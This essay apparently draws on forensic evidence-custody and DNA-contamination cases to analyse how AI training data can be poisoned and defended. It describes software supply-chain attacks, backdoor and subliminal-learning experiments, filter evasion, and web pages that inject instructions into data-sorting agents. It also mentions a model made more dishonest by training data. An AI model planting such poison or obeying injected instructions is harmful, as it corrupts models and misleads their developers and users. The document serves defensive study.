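The first, on May 11, struck TanStack, a popular family of packages for building websites. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) is the account from StepSecurity, the firm that discovered the attack. The attacker got code into a store of files that TanStack's automatic release process reused. When that process next ran, the code stole the temporary credential that identified the process and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages directly to npm. The malware then used stolen credentials to infect packages from other organizations,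 including the AI company Mistral.

The malicious packages carried valid SLSA attestations, which Kurmi reported as Level 3. The SLSA project's own analysis, *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), confirms that the signatures were valid and that the attestations named the correct source, release process and build platform. Nobody could tell them from attestations on legitimate packages. But the analysis puts npm's built-in system at Level 2, which requires a hosted build platform and authenticated records. Level 3 also requires that one build can't influence another or reach the signing key, and the attack depended on doing both.

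The project has an obvious interest in finding that its highest level would have stopped the attack, but its argument is sound because this attack could not have worked on a platform that met those two requirements. The requirements do not cover the misconfigured check that first let the attacker's code run, which SLSA treats as outside its scope. The project also concedes the larger point, which Kurmi makes too, that an attestation identifies the process that built a package but does not show whether someone had hijacked that process.

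As in Boston, there was a warning sign. Both release runs that published malicious packages failed because a test had failed, and the normal publishing step never ran, yet the packages still appeared on npm. By SLSA's estimate, an alert for packages published by a failed run would have caught this within minutes, but standard tools for checking attestations don't check whether the run succeeded.

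The second attack, known as Miasma, came less than three weeks later. On May 29, according to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), an attacker inserted malicious code using a GitHub account belonging to the company's development team. The account had been compromised through an infected code editor extension. Red Hat identified 32 affected packages, and Microsoft (2026) counted more than 90 malicious versions of them, carrying "authentic provenance signatures". The security company Wiz also found valid SLSA attestations.

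Elsewhere, Microsoft's report refers to "forged" provenance on packages that the malware later infected. The two descriptions are consistent if the malware used stolen credentials to obtain real signatures on misleading statements. Farak did much the same when she stole from samples and then put them in bags bearing her supervisor's real initials.

Red Hat found no product that contained the malicious versions and closed the incident on June 17. The wider campaign was more disruptive. Tenable's *What the Miasma campaign reveals about the new supply chain threat model* estimates that the packages had 80,000 to 117,000 downloads a week, and reports that GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within five days.

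The same thing could happen to a dataset, because the programs that filter and deduplicate text are built from packages like these. One of the infected packages on Kurmi's list is a preprocessing library for machine learning. An attacker who took over a filtering program this way could add 250 documents and let the pipeline sign the result. The attacker could also use a stolen cloud password to get into the developer's data storage.

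### Requiring a second person

Banerjee and Aarne want more than one person to approve any change to a dataset. This is probably the right answer to the Red Hat attack, because one stolen account was enough to insert the code. The rule would have to cover every branch (parallel copy of the source code), not only the main one, because Wiz found that a change to any branch started the malicious release process. Tenable also advises companies to have a person approve each publication.

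A second approver would not have had a chance to stop the attack on TanStack. The attacker only proposed a change from outside the project, and the project's automatic checks ran the proposed code before anyone accepted it.

Such rules broke down at both laboratories. At the Hinton laboratory, one chemist was supposed to make a preliminary identification and another to confirm it, but the inspector general found samples for which one chemist had done all the testing. Dookhan also served as a quality-control reviewer. In Amherst, the supervisor's initials were supposed to show that he had packed the bag, but he had signed in advance to save time. Someone who reviews dataset changes all day will likewise be tempted to approve them without checking, especially if a change affects ten million documents and the screen shows only the first twenty.

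### Separating the duties

Farak could test a sample, enter the safe, adjust the heat sealer and edit the weights in the computer. If the laboratory had let chemists read the recorded weights but not change them, the weights her colleagues measured would not have matched the record. She could still have stolen from her own samples, because she weighed them herself.

The equivalent in a data pipeline is to deny the program that processes the data access to the signing key. In the example of the three files, a separate service would observe the filter's input and output and hold k₁. This is the main idea behind SLSA's Level 3. An intruder in the filter could not then sign a false statement about which files went in or which program ran. But if the filtering program was infected, the intruder could still spoil the output, and the service would sign the root of the spoiled files.

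Someone also has to run the signing service. According to SLSA, at Level 3 "the trust root moves rather than disappears", meaning that customers trust the platform instead of each developer. This is an improvement if the platform is better guarded than the average developer's laptop, which it usually is. But it also makes the platform's administrators very attractive targets, and Banerjee and Aarne's worry about executives who can override controls applies fully to them.

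### Doing the work again

Re-testing doesn't depend on the record at all, which is why it exposed Farak's counterfeits at once. It needn't cover everything to catch a careless custodian. If 2% of a chemist's certificates are wrong, the chance that a random re-test of 150 samples finds at least one is

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

Dookhan reported about 700 samples a month in her early years, so this would have meant repeating about a fifth of one month's work. But it would have revealed nothing if all her guesses were correct.

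Data is easier to re-test than seized cocaine, because a copy is as good as the original and testing doesn't use it up. Checking whether documents were added during filtering takes particularly little compute. A filter only removes documents, so every document in the output must also be in the input. A program can confirm this by looking up each output hash in the list of input hashes, without rerunning the filter. If a custodian added 250 documents to a billion, this check would find all of them, which random inspection could not do.

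A custodian who knows about this check can loosen the filter instead, so that poison already in the crawl gets through. To catch that, somebody has to rerun the original filter on the original data and compare the roots. SLSA recommends something similar for software, where independent "rebuilders" build a package from the same source on their own machines. If the results differ, at least one of the machines has a problem. Matching results don't rule out tampering, because two teams that installed the same infected library would get the same wrong result.

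Neither check works well on text that a language model has rewritten. An inspector can still compare samples of the text from before and after the rewriting, but if the custodian has altered only 250 documents, a random sample will probably miss them.

### Asking for several signatures

A developer can also refuse any dataset not signed by at least two parties. Suppose each of two signers has a 2% chance of being compromised in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that both are compromised is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. But if half of each signer's risk comes from something they share, such as the company that manages their logins, the chance that both are compromised is about 1%, or 25 times as high.

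Requiring more than one party to sign a custody record helps mostly when the signers don't share systems. Two departments of one company that use the same login system and software provide little more protection than one signer. A supplier and a customer provide more if each hashes the delivered file on its own systems. A signer who only endorses the other party's hash provides no independent check of the file.

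### Insiders, stolen logins and AI agents

Farak wanted drugs and Woods wanted to get through the work, and neither seems to have intended sabotage. With training data, too, the most common dishonest custodian is probably someone taking a shortcut, such as a contractor who has a chatbot write the examples or a reviewer who marks them as checked without reading them. The record would show a reviewer's name and a time for every example even though that reviewer was dry labbing.

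This kind of cheating removes the check that poisoning has to get past, though it isn't itself poisoning, since nobody intends any particular effect on the model. If the reviewer doesn't read the examples, a malicious contractor doesn't have to make them look innocent.

When an attacker uses a stolen login, the custody record names the account's owner, who did nothing wrong. The record still gives investigators an account and a time from which to trace everything else the account touched. Red Hat's investigators, for example, traced one compromised account to 32 packages. The record can help prevent an attack only if the system requires another check besides the login, such as a second approval or an output that matches an independent run.

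AI agents increasingly do the work of custodians. A developer may let an agent write filters, fix formatting errors or decide which documents to keep. The agent needs an account to do this, and it often borrows an engineer's. The record then doesn't show whether a change came from the engineer, the agent, or malware that had taken over the agent. The Mini Shai-Hulud malware, for example, installed itself in the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so that it would survive a restart. An agent should at least have its own account, with permission to propose changes but no access to the signing key or the log.

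Unlike evidence clerks, agents can also be manipulated by the material they handle, because they read it and may follow instructions it contains. An attacker could publish a page that tells any agent sorting web text to rate the page highly and keep its neighbors. The page would reach the custodian by the normal route, as part of the data to be sorted.

Requiring a second agent to approve the first one's decisions helps less than requiring a second person would. If both agents run on the same model, a page that fools one will probably fool the other, and any backdoor in the model is present in both. It is better to have an ordinary program compare the input and output hashes, because it does not act on claims or instructions in the documents.

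## Contamination controls in DNA laboratories and data pipelines

Comparing hashes exposes documents added inside the pipeline, but not pages that an attacker poisoned before the crawler collected them. Those pages fall under the fourth premise of the argument for custody, that controls catch what was already contaminated at collection. DNA laboratories have a similar problem with stray human DNA, and several have published how often they find it.

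*Forensic trace DNA*, a review article, lists four points when stray DNA can get onto an exhibit: before the crime, after the crime but before the scene is secured, during the search, and in the laboratory. Police custody covers only the last two.

### How a laboratory controls stray DNA

In the guidance *DNA contamination controls* (2023), Britain's Forensic Science Regulator accepts that laboratories can't eliminate contamination, so the guidance sets out ways to detect it as well as prevent it.

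The basic test for contamination is the blank, a tube with no human DNA that goes through the same steps as the real samples. If a DNA profile appears in the blank, it must have come from the materials, the equipment, another sample or a member of staff. Blanks are good at revealing problems that affect a whole batch, but they can miss a single drop of one sample that lands in another sample's tube.

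Separate work areas help prevent contamination. To analyze a tiny trace of DNA, a laboratory copies it many times, and a speck of the copied material can overwhelm a fresh sample. Laboratories following the guidance therefore do the work before and after copying in different rooms. Samples ideally pass from the first room to the second through a hatch, and staff change their protective clothing before returning to the first.

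An elimination database holds the DNA profiles of people who might contaminate an exhibit by accident, such as analysts and crime-scene officers. If the profile from a swab matches the officer who collected it, the laboratory can investigate contamination before the police follow a false lead. Laboratories also compare samples with each other, because the same unexpected profile in unrelated cases suggests a common source of contamination.

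Swabs, tubes and other consumables should be certified free of detectable human DNA. Before using a new robot, a laboratory can fill a plate in a checkerboard pattern, alternating blanks with the most concentrated samples it expects to handle. Any DNA in the blanks shows that the robot splashes or drips.

Blind proficiency tests check the staff as well as the equipment. Someone submits a made-up case with a known answer, and the analysts process it without knowing it is a test.

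### The Phantom of Heilbronn

For more than 15 years, German police hunted a woman whose DNA connected her to six murders (BBC News, *'DNA bungle' haunts German police*, 2009). Her profile appeared at more than 40 crime scenes in Germany, Austria and France (Nogel, *Toward a European standard for elimination DNA databases*, 2026). In March 2009 the police admitted that she had never existed. The DNA belonged to a factory worker in Bavaria who had accidentally contaminated the cotton swabs that police used to collect evidence.

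Investigators tested 96 unused swabs and found matching DNA on seven, Fox News reported. At that rate, a laboratory that tested one unused swab would have missed the problem 93% of the time. For a 95% chance of finding it, the laboratory would have needed about 40:

1 − (89/96)⁴⁰ ≈ 95%

A blank made without a swab would not have detected the contamination. An elimination database of police and laboratory staff would also have missed it, because the worker belonged to neither group. Every officer who used the swabs could have kept a perfect custody record and still missed it, because the contamination happened before there was any evidence to record.

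According to The Local, Greiner Bio-One, one of the companies that made the swabs, pointed to certificates of their quality and said they were for medical use, not analytical use. A sterile swab can be suitable for a hospital and still carry readable DNA.

### Farah Jama and Adam Scott

In 2006, police in Melbourne arrested 19-year-old Farah Jama for a rape at a nightclub. Jama said he had been across the city, reading the Koran to his critically ill father, and his father, brother and friend supported his account. A forensic scientist put the chance that the DNA came from anyone else at one in 800 billion, according to *DNA in the dock* (2018), and the jury convicted him. He spent 16 months in jail before prosecutors conceded they couldn't rule out contamination.

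Crime Magazine's *The Crime That Never Happened* describes how the contamination probably occurred. A microscope slide near the examination bed already carried male DNA from about a day earlier, when the same doctor had been working there. The doctor dabbed the woman's sample onto that slide, sealed it in an evidence bag and handed it to the police, so the seal preserved a sample that was already contaminated.

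The one-in-800-billion figure measured how rarely two people share a DNA profile. It did not account for the chance that Jama's own DNA had reached the slide by accident, which must have been far larger. Crikey reported that retired judge Frank Vincent, who investigated the case, criticized sloppy medical examinations and widespread ignorance about DNA among the professionals who relied on it.

The error in Adam Scott's case happened in a laboratory. *Report into the circumstances of a complaint* (Rennison, 2012) describes how the company LGC Forensics processed Scott's saliva on October 6, 2011, after a spitting incident in Exeter. A robot extracted the DNA in disposable plastic trays. A technician should have thrown the trays away after use, but somebody loaded them again, and a swab from a rape victim in Manchester went into the cell that had held Scott's saliva.

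The blank in that batch showed a strong DNA profile, which indicated contamination. A colleague told the scientist reporting on the case that the most likely cause was a problem with a single tube or pipette, and the scientist still reported that the DNA matched Scott's. Staff had caught another stack of reused trays the day before the colleague's message, but nobody checked properly for earlier mistakes.

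Police charged Scott on October 23 with no evidence except the DNA. He stayed in custody on the charge until prosecutors dropped it on March 7, 2012. His phone had been in Plymouth, at the other end of England, a few hours after the attack, and a detective who doubted the DNA result pressed for more tests. The laboratory first re-tested the extract that already contained Scott's DNA, so it found his profile again. It did not find his profile when it went back to the original swabs.

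The robot's log helped prove what had happened because it showed that Scott's saliva and the victim's sample had occupied the same position in a tray. LGC then compared the profiles from about 26,000 samples and found no other contamination. A data pipeline needs similar logs. It also needs the raw files, because re-checking only the cleaned dataset would repeat the mistake of re-testing the contaminated extract.

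### How often contamination happens

The Netherlands Forensic Institute encourages staff to report every quality problem without fear of blame. Kloosterman, Sjerps and Quak (2014), in *Error Rates in Forensic DNA Analysis*, published its record for 2008 to 2012. A talk by Kloosterman (2014), in *Framework for Registration, Classification and Evaluation of errors*, gives yearly figures that add up to 501 contaminations. Nogel reports a newer figure from Austria, and Basset and Castella (2019), in *Positive impact of DNA contamination minimization procedures taken within the laboratory*, give one for a Swiss laboratory:

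| Place and period | Number examined | Contaminations found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2008–2012 | 472,127 analyses | 501 | 0.11% |
| Switzerland, 2012–2017 | 77,962 traces | 260 | 0.33% |
| Austria, 17 years | about 46,000 traces | 347 | 0.75% |

These rates aren't strictly comparable, since the Dutch count includes contaminated blanks and the other two concern crime-scene traces. They also depend on how thoroughly people look for contamination. When Norwegian researchers compared the DNA of just 51 police officers with about 25,500 samples, they found 16 previously missed contaminations. *Forensic DNA elimination databases in Europe* (Nogel, Pádár and Kovács, 2025) reports 2,811 contaminations in the UK by April 2023, which led to the deletion of 2,145 crime-scene profiles from the national database.

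Nearly half the Dutch contaminations, 238 of 501, were found in blanks and other control samples, although these are normally a small minority of the samples a laboratory tests. Foreign DNA is obvious in a blank but can pass for the culprit's in a crime sample, so laboratories probably miss a good deal of it.

Few contaminations lead to a wrong conclusion. The Dutch institute recorded 21 false matches or false exclusions over the five years, and 13 came from misinterpreting or misreporting a correct analysis. For a laboratory, one known contamination in about 940 analyses is tolerable because each usually affects a single case. At the same rate, a corpus of a billion documents would contain about a million contaminated documents, all affecting the same model.

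### Repairs after Heilbronn

The Heilbronn case helped bring about ISO 18385, an international standard for products used to collect and analyze DNA. According to SelectScience's *Preventing DNA Contamination*, an article linked to the laboratory supplier Eppendorf, manufacturers must keep human DNA out of production and verify that finished products are free of it. They must also help laboratories compare an unexplained profile with those of the manufacturer's employees, which would have caught the Bavarian worker's DNA.

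The best evidence that contamination controls work comes from changes inside a laboratory rather than from the standard. Basset and Castella's laboratory moved to a new building in 2015. It separated offices from work areas, gave staff different disposable coats for different zones, and split up the collection of traces so that whoever handled the swab touched nothing else. Contaminations by staff fell from 17 in the three years before the move to 4 in the three years after, a statistically significant drop. The laboratory introduced robots at the same time, so nobody can tell which change helped most.

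Contaminations by police fell only from 129 to 102, which could easily be due to chance. Police caused 89% of the contaminations in the study, so the laboratory had fixed the smaller part of the problem. An AI developer that tightens its internal pipeline but keeps collecting text from the open web is in much the same position.

### Matching the controls to training data

Of the laboratory controls, separate rooms have the closest counterpart in data pipelines. A developer can keep the raw crawl in storage that the filtering programs may read but not change, and let only those programs write to the cleaned dataset, so that data moves in one direction. Laboratories take particular care with copied DNA, and developers have a similar reason to be careful with text written by models, because one model can produce millions of examples. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass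 a hidden loyalty to its successors through such text. Developers should therefore keep model-written text separate from other sources until somebody has checked it.

Blanks are harder to imitate in a data pipeline, because a laboratory knows that a blank started out empty, but nobody can guarantee that a large sample of the web contains no poison. A developer can instead send a fixed set of known documents through the pipeline and check whether anything extra comes out. This would reveal an intruder adding files, but not a poisoned page that was already in the crawl.

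An elimination database is like a list of known bad material, such as fingerprints of poisoned documents or the domains of a propaganda network. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes recommends that countries also share unidentified profiles found in blanks, since these may come from a manufacturer's staff. AI developers could similarly share fingerprints of poisoned documents. Such lists work for material that stays the same, as an analyst's DNA does, but an attacker can have a language model reword a document in seconds.

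The data pipeline's consumables include its filters, which are often small models trained on their own data. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack in which someone poisons a filter's training data so that the filter later lets other poison through. This is the closest parallel to the contaminated swabs, because the tool is contaminated before it touches any of the pipeline's data. Certifying a filter would require a custody record for its training data.

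A laboratory can quarantine a new delivery of swabs until it has tested some of them. A developer can easily copy this procedure for a new source of text, but choosing the test is difficult.

Testers can train a small model on the source and look for bad behavior. This could reveal a heavy political slant or text that damages the model generally, but a backdoor is likely to stay hidden unless they happen to use its trigger. The small model may also learn less than the full-sized one would. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the agent backdoor worked far less often in the smallest model than in the largest.

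Testing the new source alone can also mislead. Clarke and colleagues found that a set of old bird names produced a much stronger backdoor when mixed with clean examples. The trial model should therefore train on the new source mixed with data the developer already uses. Even then, a clean result would be weaker evidence than a clean batch of swabs, because the laboratory knows it is looking for human DNA, while the developer may not know what behavior to look for.

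### Planting known poison

A developer can test the filters by planting samples they should catch, a method Banerjee and Aarne call canary testing. If these samples get through, somebody may have replaced or weakened the filter. The planted samples serve the same purpose as positive controls in a DNA laboratory, which contain known DNA that the test has to detect.

A developer can test a filter with little effort by planting samples. Suppose the filter has to catch at least a share c of the poison, and it catches all n planted documents. If its true catch rate were below c, the chance of catching all n would be less than cⁿ. The developer can be 95% confident that the filter meets the required rate once cⁿ falls below 0.05.

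With the earlier target of leaving at most 100 poisoned documents in the corpus, the numbers are:

| Poisoned documents in the corpus | Share the filter must catch | Planted documents needed, with none missed |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 60% | 6 |
| 2,500 | 96% | 74 |
| 25,000 | 99.6% | 748 |
| 1 million | 99.99% | about 30,000 |

These numbers apply to real poison only if it resembles the planted kind. A filter that catches 748 documents full of gibberish may still pass every document containing a plausible false claim.

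Planted poison can also end up in the real data. Basset and Castella list positive controls among the occasional sources of contamination in their laboratory. A developer can reduce this risk by testing on a copy of the pipeline, recording the hash of every planted document, and checking that none of those hashes appears in the final dataset. This check misses documents that a language model has rewritten along the way, which is a good reason to plant poison that would do no harm if the model being trained learned it.

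### Mithridates

A pipeline's resistance to poisoning depends on its training settings as well as its filters, because the settings affect how much poisoned data a model can train on before it learns a backdoor. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) introduces a way to measure that amount.

The researchers planted a backdoor that was very easy to learn. The poisoned examples linked a particular label to a trigger, an artificial pattern covering 5% of an image or text. The researchers trained 27 models with different shares of poisoned data, from 0.001% to 1% of the training set, and tested how often the trigger worked. The "resistance point" is roughly the share of poisoned data at which the backdoor reaches half its maximum success rate.

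Real attackers would normally want a less conspicuous trigger or a more complicated behavior, which a model needs more poisoned examples to learn. The easy backdoor therefore gives a cautious estimate of how few examples an unknown attack might need. The researchers then tried 360 combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate and the amount of random label noise, to find ones that raised the resistance point without making the model much less accurate.

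Converting their percentages into numbers of examples gives these results for three of their datasets:

| Dataset | Poisoned examples at the resistance point, before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 small images | 3 → 16 | 89.3% → 86.5% |
| ImageNet, 1.28 million images | about 51 → 128 | 57.9% → 54.6% |
| RTE, 2,490 pairs of text passages | 10 → 39 | 70.2% → 68.9% |

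The new settings also helped against four more realistic backdoors on CIFAR-10, which then needed 2.7 to 3.7 times as much poison as before. That is a useful gain for the loss of a few points of accuracy, but larger gains soon reduced accuracy much more. Raising resistance to the easy backdoor about ninefold lowered accuracy by 14.8 percentage points, and raising it about a hundredfold lowered accuracy by 42.4.

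Settings that keep a model from learning from a handful of poisoned examples also tend to make it ignore rare but legitimate ones. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90% of the cat pictures from CIFAR-10, the resistant settings made the model worse at recognizing cats.

They worked with image classifiers and a small language model, most of which took minutes to train. Nobody could afford hundreds of full training runs of a frontier model, so a developer would have to use small models and hope the results carried over. It would also make sense to report the resistance point as a number of documents, since Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the training data. Their fine-tuning results support the basic idea, because lowering the learning rate made the attack need more poisoned examples.

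### Newer tests of filters

Researchers have recently planted known poison mainly to test filters, and the results depend heavily on how they set up the test. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes text that makes a model reveal whether it trained on a particular dataset. A standard quality filter from NVIDIA flagged every one of these texts, but the researchers had not tried to disguise them.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test of four filters on 100 poisoned and 5,040 clean examples. For three of the filters, the researchers set the cutoff to flag 2% of the examples because they knew that about 2% were poisoned. A developer who receives a file from a contractor doesn't know what share of it is poisoned.

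A filter's alarms are also less reliable when poison is rare. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) mixed known amounts of poison into ordinary chatbot conversations and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how worrying the samples were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven samples with the highest rating were poison. At 6.25% it was three of five, and at 3.125% it was one of three. These counts are tiny, but one would expect a decline.

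If 250 documents in a billion were poisoned, a filter that caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of clean documents would flag about a million documents, of which about one in 4,000 would be poisoned. Investigating them all would be impractical, but the developer could easily delete them. A laboratory doesn't have that option when the sample is the only swab from a victim.

Deletion still does some harm if it mostly removes certain kinds of writing. *TraceGuard* (2026), which presents a filter for data that combines images and text, tests the filter on unpoisoned datasets to measure how much good material it removes. The paper also cautions against treating removal as proof that a contributor meant harm. Laboratories have the same reason not to treat a match in an elimination database as misconduct, since almost one in ten registered police officers in Austria had contaminated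 at least one sample.

### Accidents and attackers

Contamination in forensic laboratories is normally accidental, which makes it easier to control. The factory worker in Bavaria wasn't trying to get past a blank, and a reused tray is no more likely to contaminate a sample that nobody will check. If a laboratory keeps the same procedures, last year's contamination rate is a fair guide to next year's.

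A filter's measured catch rate is a much worse guide, because an attacker can respond to the filter. Suppose the filter catches 99.9% of planted poison samples. An attacker who knows nothing about it would have to get about 250,000 documents into the crawl for 250 to survive. Banerjee and Aarne do a similar calculation in tokens and get 287 million, which is still only 0.00029% of their hypothetical frontier model's training data.

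But an attacker who has a copy of the filter can write 250,000 drafts, run them through it privately and publish only the 250 that pass. The filter would then catch none of the published poison, even though it would still score just as well on the planted samples. Premise four is therefore fairly sound for accidental or clumsy contamination, but it can fail completely against an attacker who knows the controls. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes poison that can pass even filters that defenders have tuned to that particular attack.

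Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping filters secret and dividing the work among teams so that few employees understand the whole system. They acknowledge that this slows the work, could make the filters worse and gives more power to the few people who understand the whole system. A filter that closely resembles a public one is also hard to keep secret.

The attack exercises that Banerjee and Aarne propose would be a more realistic test than planting old poison. Security firms would try to poison a model on a separate test system, starting with full access and knowledge of the defenses and getting less help in each round. This would show how much an attacker has to know to succeed. They are unsure how to run such an exercise for pretraining, because later training might remove the poison and an attack on a real training run could waste millions of dollars.

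At least some of these exercises should be blind, like a laboratory's proficiency tests, so that the developer also learns how its staff respond to an alarm. In Scott's case, the scientist reporting on the samples learned of the DNA in the blank eleven days before the police charged Scott.

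## Poisoned data that looks harmless

A filter that catches every planted sample of gibberish can still miss other kinds of poison. The fourth premise in the argument for custody is that controls catch data that was already contaminated at collection. That premise holds only if a reader or a program can tell poison from ordinary data, and several experiments since 2025 suggest that sometimes neither can do so.

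### Number lists that pass on a preference

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded answers that contained anything other than such numbers and fine-tuned another copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. When they asked the student for its favorite animal, it often named the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for four animals in Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B.

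Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes which numbers it writes. The student learns to imitate those numbers by acquiring nearly the same shift, which also gives it a liking for owls. This also explains why some preferences don't transfer. For four of the 16 animals they tried, adding the shift directly did not make the model favor the animal, and none of those four preferences passed to a student. Different models represent owls differently, so the teacher and student usually have to be fine-tuned from the same base model for a preference to pass between them.

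The effect doesn't depend on numbers. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) produced it with lists of names, worked answers to quiz questions and summaries of news stories. In the summaries, a preference for whales transferred at close to 100%, while a preference for giraffes didn't transfer at all, and the researchers don't explain why. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the effect can survive a faithful paraphrase, so rewording the data isn't a reliable defense.

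Still, the effect is fragile. Nearly all the work on open models uses LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it freezes the model and trains a small add-on. When Nief and colleagues trained all of a model's weights instead, the effect disappeared. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. Before training, Qwen named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers. It was then trained on numbers generated by a model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. After that, it named the wolf 97.9% of the time under the same prompt, but only 13.0% with no system prompt and 0.9% with Qwen's usual one.

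Nief and colleagues conclude that this is an unstable way to pass on behavior. That is fair, but a preference that appears under only one system prompt also fits the description of a backdoor, and a company may use the same system prompt for all its customers. The result for full training is more reassuring, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the same limit applies to GPT-4.1.

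An attacker would also need a lot of data. The students in these experiments trained on 10,000 examples each, and *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) puts the usual number in the tens of thousands.

### Triggers that are missing from the data

In an inductive backdoor, neither the trigger nor the behavior appears in the training data. The term comes from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025) by Betley and colleagues. They trained a model on the goals of the friendly robot in the later *Terminator* films. When they told the model that the year was 1984, the year in which the first film is set, it adopted the goals of the murderous robot in that film. A search of the training data for murderous goals would have found nothing, because the model drew them from what it had already learned about the films.

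*Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) gives partial support from a more practical setting. Its model wrote insecure code when it inferred that it was working alongside other AI agents. The researchers trained it on a broad set of clues that other agents were present, then tested it on five kinds of clue they had left out. The backdoor worked 97.6% of the time by one measure and 66% by a stricter one. A model trained on a narrow set of clues scored 18.5% on the first measure. The broad dataset was also larger, so size may explain some of the difference. The training data presumably included the insecure code, so the model only had to infer the trigger.

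*Winter Soldier* describes something similar in pretraining, although its purpose was to help dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data. The researchers trained models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 5 to 10 billion tokens, of which less than 0.005% were poison. Given a secret prompt, the models ranked the tokens of a secret reply among the most likely continuations, though neither the prompt nor the reply was in the corpus. For the largest model, the probability of this happening by chance was about 1 in 10⁵⁵.

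To use this method, an attacker must know which tokenizer the target model uses to split text into tokens, and must train their own model. The poison is a jumble of words that a quality filter easily catches. *Winter Soldier* therefore shows that poisoned data can produce a behavior that doesn't appear in it, but not that such data can look harmless.

These results weaken Banerjee's case for keeping exact copies of the training data, because running those copies through the finished model can't set off a backdoor whose trigger isn't in the data.

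### What readers notice

People are poor at predicting such effects from the data. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) collected 6,575 small datasets that change a model's behavior in ways their content doesn't suggest. One consists of everyday questions and answers, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies. They showed 64 of these datasets to machine-learning researchers and asked which of eight behaviors each would cause. The 21 participants who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

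A frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 86%. When it missed the intended behavior, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which often counted as correct because two-thirds of the datasets happened to cause that too. When only the intended behavior counted, the model scored 57% and the researchers 21%, against 12.5% for guessing. A developer's reviewers would have a harder job, because they wouldn't have a list of eight possibilities to choose from.

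Many of the side effects were modest, though, and some vanished when the team trained on the same data again. The datasets were also tiny, at about 150 examples each. But a similar effect has occurred by accident in a commercial model. Ye and colleagues cite a business-skills dataset that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7 and that turned out, after deployment, to have made the model more dishonest.

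Adding clean data can also strengthen behavior worse than using old bird names. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on examples of cheating at programming tasks, each with an instruction that called for cheating. When later given that instruction, the model misbehaved about 7% of the time if it had trained on those examples alone, but 16% of the time if they had made up a fifth of the data and the rest was clean.

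### A judge who knows the attack

The most direct test of data inspection is *Phantom Transfer*, which adapts subliminal learning to ordinary questions and answers. A teacher model with a hidden preference for one target (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom) wrote short answers to general requests, such as converting a temperature or explaining what an API is. The researchers removed anything that hinted at the target. They then fine-tuned four student models on up to 52,000 of the remaining examples and asked each student 50 times, in different words, to name its favorite religion, leader or country. Students trained on clean data almost never named the target.

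The researchers tried 11 defenses. They told one AI judge how the attack worked, which model had written the data and what the target was. It flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned examples. Here is how often GPT-4.1 named the target after training on what was left, or on answers that another model had paraphrased:

| Target | Random 10% removed | Informed judge | All answers paraphrased |
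|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

*Phantom Transfer* calls the reductions marginal. That seems right for the judge but seems to understate the effect of paraphrasing, which cut the rate for Reagan from 78% to 24% in the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. A developer still would not want to release either model.

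The judge was competent enough to catch every poisoned example in two datasets from the paper by Betley and colleagues, including one about Israeli dishes that makes models favor Israel. Banerjee and Aarne write that they know of no technique for detecting inductive backdoors, subliminal learning or Phantom Transfer. The judge's success suggests that a reader can catch some data that works by generalization, but only after somebody has explained what to look for. In GPT-4.1 mini, a classifier trained on real samples of the poison did better than the judge for three of the four targets. It eliminated the effect for Stalin but left rates of 34% to 56% for the others.

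Unlike subliminal learning, this attack works across model families. Data written by Google's Gemma 3 made Alibaba's Qwen3-14B name Reagan in 96% of answers, although Gemma 4 named him in only 6%. The team also built a version in which mentions of Reagan triggered the fondness for Catholicism.

Most of the datasets were entirely poisoned, and the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 and 6,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for gibberish. A few hundred poisoned examples hidden in a large dataset would therefore probably do little here. The researchers also didn't test whether human reviewers would notice something the AI judges missed.

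### The argument for knowing the origin

If nobody can tell whether an example is poisoned by reading it, the remaining evidence is where it came from and what happened to it on the way. Poison that looks harmless would therefore make custody more valuable. *Phantom Transfer* also recommends tracking where data came from, and auditing whole datasets and finished models. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record which model wrote each machine-written example, and to be especially suspicious of text from the model they are training.

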